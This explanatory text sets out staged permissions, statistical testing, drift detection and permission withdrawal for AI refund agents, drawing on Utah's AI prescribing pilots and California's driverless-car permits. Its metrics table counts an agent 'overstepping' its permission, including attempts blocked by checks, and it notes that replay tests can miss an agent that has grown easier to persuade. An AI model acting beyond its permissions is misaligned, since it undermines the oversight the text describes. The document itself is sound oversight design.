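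Two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Utah allows for this in its Doctronic pilot, where reviewers use an established scoring procedure to assess the risk of each disagreement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). An operator of refund agents could likewise distinguish a clumsy email from a wrong payment.

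An agent and its reviewer can also agree because they have made the same mistake. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objects to treating prescription renewals as low-risk because they often require judgment, for example about whether laboratory work is overdue. If the AI doesn't ask about the laboratory test and the physician reads only the AI's summary, both may reach the same wrong decision. A reviewer therefore needs the original records as well as the agent's account of them.

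In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That is a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it doesn't settle the board's worry about the later ones. Settling that depends on the results from the first 250 patients.

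#### What the pilot leaves untested

Suppose one Nolla patient in a thousand has a rare condition that looks like acne. The chance that the first 500 patients include at least one such case is 39%, so a clean record gives almost no evidence of how the app handles the condition.

Doctronic has a similar problem with common conditions, because its pilot covers nearly 200 medications. If the first stage's 250 patients were spread evenly, there would be little more than one per medication. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the first stage as covering 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be far more informative, but the agreement sets the total at 250 patients.

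Success in Utah is also only partial evidence about another state. The app's reading of a face should carry over if the patients are similar, but the rules on who may prescribe can differ. Utah also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app is a medical device that needed federal review before the pilot began.

### Approval place by place in medicine and driving

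The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* argues that current evidence may support supervised use in selected workflows but doesn't justify autonomous prescribing. It calls for local validation, meaning a test in each hospital or pharmacy that will use the system, along with pharmacist oversight and traceable decisions. One of its reasons is that researchers have evaluated such systems only in a limited range of structured, well-resourced settings.

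California regulates self-driving cars in steps much like the five above. A company needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer the cars to the public. The permits cover stated areas and conditions, so permission to drive in San Francisco doesn't extend to every other city in the state.

Permission can be withdrawn through the same steps. In October 2023, after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and public service but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place. Similarly, an operator can go back to requiring approval before a refund agent acts, instead of switching the agent off. This keeps the service running and provides evidence about whether the problem is gone.

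### Looking for rare exceptions on purpose

Suppose one refund request in 200 at Birch concerns a recalled product, and the agent gets every one of them wrong. These errors affect only 0.5% of all refund requests. A random test of 299 requests would include no recalled products 22% of the time, and the agent could then pass without an error.

To show that the agent fails on fewer than 5% of recalls, Birch needs 59 recall cases that the agent handles without a failure. It would take about 11,800 ordinary requests to produce that many. Staff can instead search the archive for past recalls, borrow cases from Alder, or write new ones and have a model play the customer.

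Medical tests have the same shortage. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* studied an AI aid for pharmacists using 213 prescriptions, only five of which gave a patient two drugs for the same purpose. Even if a system caught all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45%. The study treats its findings on this kind of error as exploratory and recommends larger samples that cover uncommon combinations.

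A test with many deliberately chosen exceptions overstates how often the agent will fail in use, so the operator has to weight the results by how common each kind of case is. Suppose the agent fails 3 of 300 ordinary requests (1%) and 12 of 60 recalls (20%). The raw failure rate is 15 in 360, or 4.2%. But recalls make up only 0.5% of Birch's traffic, so the expected rate in use is 0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 20%, or about 1.1%. The 20% is still the more useful number, because it shows why the finance manager should keep recalls at approval first.

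The sampling stage needs the same care, because a 10% random sample has a one in ten chance of including a mistake that affects one customer. If the mistake affects ten customers, reviewers have a 65% chance of seeing at least one case. Besides the random sample, staff at Cedar could review every refusal sent to a large customer and every refund just under the limit.

### When a site is too small to test

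Suppose the company has grown to ten subsidiaries, and the newest, Dogwood, gets only 40 refund requests a month. Collecting 299 cases would take seven and a half months, and by then the model or the rules would probably have changed.

Dogwood may not need that many. By the earlier rule for when to ask, the agent may act alone if the chance of a mistake times the loss is less than the cost of asking. Putting the 3/n bound into that rule gives the number of clean cases needed before the agent can act alone:

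n = 3 × loss ÷ cost of asking

| Loss from one mistake | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 6% | About 50 |
| $400 | 1.5% | About 200 |
| $200,000 | 0.003% | About 100,000 |

When asking costs $6 a case, Dogwood could let the agent pay refunds of up to $100 after five or six weeks. The loss has to include everything at stake, such as a customer who leaves. The last row shows that testing can't justify letting the agent delete valuable records without asking.

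Dogwood can also stay at approval first indefinitely. Approving 40 requests a month costs $240, which may be less than building a good test. The cost objection is strongest for a company with hundreds of such sites, where approval costs add up and no single site ever provides enough evidence.

#### Borrowing evidence from similar sites

Partial pooling combines a site's own results with those of other sites. The estimate for the site is a weighted average:

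estimate = n/(n + k) × the site's own rate + k/(n + k) × the group's average rate

Here n is the number of cases at the site, and k is the number of cases the group's record counts as. The estimate stays close to the group's average when the site has few cases and moves toward the site's own record as cases accumulate.

The value of k depends on how much the sites differ. If their true failure rates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a common choice is

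k = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

Suppose the other nine sites average a 0.5% failure rate, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Then k is about 200, so their record counts as one failure in 200 cases, however many thousands they have handled. After 100 clean cases at Dogwood, which take two and a half months, the estimate is 1 in 300, or 0.33%, and the 95% upper bound is just under 1%. If the sites varied twice as much, k would fall to about 49 and Dogwood's own record would count for more. One failure in its first 100 cases would then put the estimate at 0.84%, compared with 0.67% when k is 200.

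The method assumes that, before testing, there is no reason to expect Dogwood to differ from the other nine sites. Nine sites allow only a rough estimate of σ, and three would be almost useless for estimating it, so choosing k is partly a matter of judgment.

This assumption fails at an unusual site. Suppose Dogwood sells mostly to large customers who expect a telephone call, and the agent fails in 5% of cases there. It would still have a 36% chance of handling the first 20 cases without a failure. Dogwood's own record would then give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, which is suitably cautious, but the pooled record would give a bound of 1.4%, well below the true rate. Even after five failures in 100 cases, the pooled estimate would be only 2%.

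The operator can reduce this danger by pooling only the skills that the sites share. Reading an order date is the same job everywhere, so evidence from Alder is useful at Dogwood, but evidence about the telephone call has to come from sites that have the habit. The operator can also compare the site's own result with the pooled one, and stop pooling if they are far apart. Without this check, an overall average could hide one bad site, and so could partial pooling, to a lesser degree.

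### What to measure at each site

| Measure | What to count | Why it needs its own number |
|---|---|---|
| Overstepping | Actions outside the permission, including attempts that a check blocked | A blocked attempt does no harm today but shows what the agent would do without the check |
| Needless referrals | Cases the agent referred although its permission covered them | They take up reviewers' time without making any decision safer |
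| Referrals answered wrongly | Wrong answers by reviewers, found by a second reviewer or by test cases | Otherwise the agent gets the blame for the reviewer's mistake |
| Harm by severity | Minor, moderate and severe cases, each counted separately | Fifty clumsy emails and one deleted account don't belong in one average |

Each count needs the number of tasks beside it, and each site needs its own row. A fall in referrals at Cedar could mean that the agent has learned the rules or that it no longer asks when it should, and only the overstepping count can show which.

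Refusals need as much checking as payments. A customer whom the agent wrongly turns away may just leave, and no refund record will show the mistake. The Doctronic agreement deals with this by requiring monthly reports of how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and, separately, with its denials. Later stages keep the first stage's measures and add new ones, such as how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human review. Those requests cost the company nothing to collect and may be the first sign of trouble.

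### When to test again

A test result applies to one model, one set of rules and one set of systems, and it becomes weaker evidence if any of them changes.

| Change | What to test again | Where the agent restarts |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | All the replay cases | Shadow, or approval first if important answers changed |
| Changed rule | Cases the rule decides, and some it shouldn't affect | Approval first, for those cases |
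| New software or data source | Cases that use it, and every check in code | Shadow |
| New product or type of customer | New cases of that kind | Approval first, for that kind |

Replay makes a new model fairly quick to check. If the old and new versions give the same answer to 970 of 1,000 past requests, a person only has to read the other 30, because the company already knows how the old version did on those 970. But replay leaves out the conversation with the customer, so an agent that has become easier to persuade would pass.

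The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to offer only the services described in its approved proposal, for 12 months. All parties must sign any amendment. If a relevant law changes, the state may require an amendment, but the old terms stay in force until the parties sign it. Keeping the old terms protects a company from a sudden shutdown, but it would be a poor default for a refund agent. When Birch lowers its limit, the agent should go back to asking about the affected refunds until someone has updated and tested its permission.

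#### Detecting drift

Sites also change gradually, without any noticeable event. New staff at Birch may start recording faults differently, or customers may learn which complaints get them money. This is called drift, and it shows up only in the figures.

Suppose reviewers at Birch check 50 random cases a week, and the agent normally fails on 1% of them. Over four weeks, they should find about two failures in 200 cases. An alarm set at six or more failures would go off by chance in only 1.6% of four-week periods. If the true failure rate rose to 4%, the alarm would have an 81% chance of going off in the first full period. A smaller rise would take longer to find, and so would any rise at Dogwood, which has only 40 cases a month.

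Some signs appear sooner because they don't depend on reviewers. The operator can track the share of tasks referred, the share blocked by checks, and the mix of requests. A sudden rise in requests that fit no rule means the test cases no longer resemble the work.

When an agent starts doing worse on live cases, weekly runs of a fixed set of test cases help to find the cause. If its results on the fixed cases have also fallen, the model, its tools or its instructions have probably changed. If they haven't, the change is more likely in the customers or the records.

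#### Withdrawing a permission

Someone needs the authority to withdraw a permission without first proving that the agent was at fault. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If the company misses an obligation, the state may instead ask for fuller reports and a plan, in which case the agreement lapses only if the plan is inadequate.

When Birch moves its agent back to approval first, the finance manager has to decide what happens to cases in progress. A customer who has already declined credit shouldn't have to start again, so the agent can pass the conversation to a person with a short summary. Birch's two reviewers wouldn't have time to check all 400 tasks an hour, so the company may have to accept fewer requests or withdraw the agent's permission only for the kind of refund that went wrong.

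The company should then search earlier cases for the same mistake. If reviewers checked a random 10% of cases and found one improper payment, the best estimate is that there were about ten, including about nine in cases nobody reviewed.
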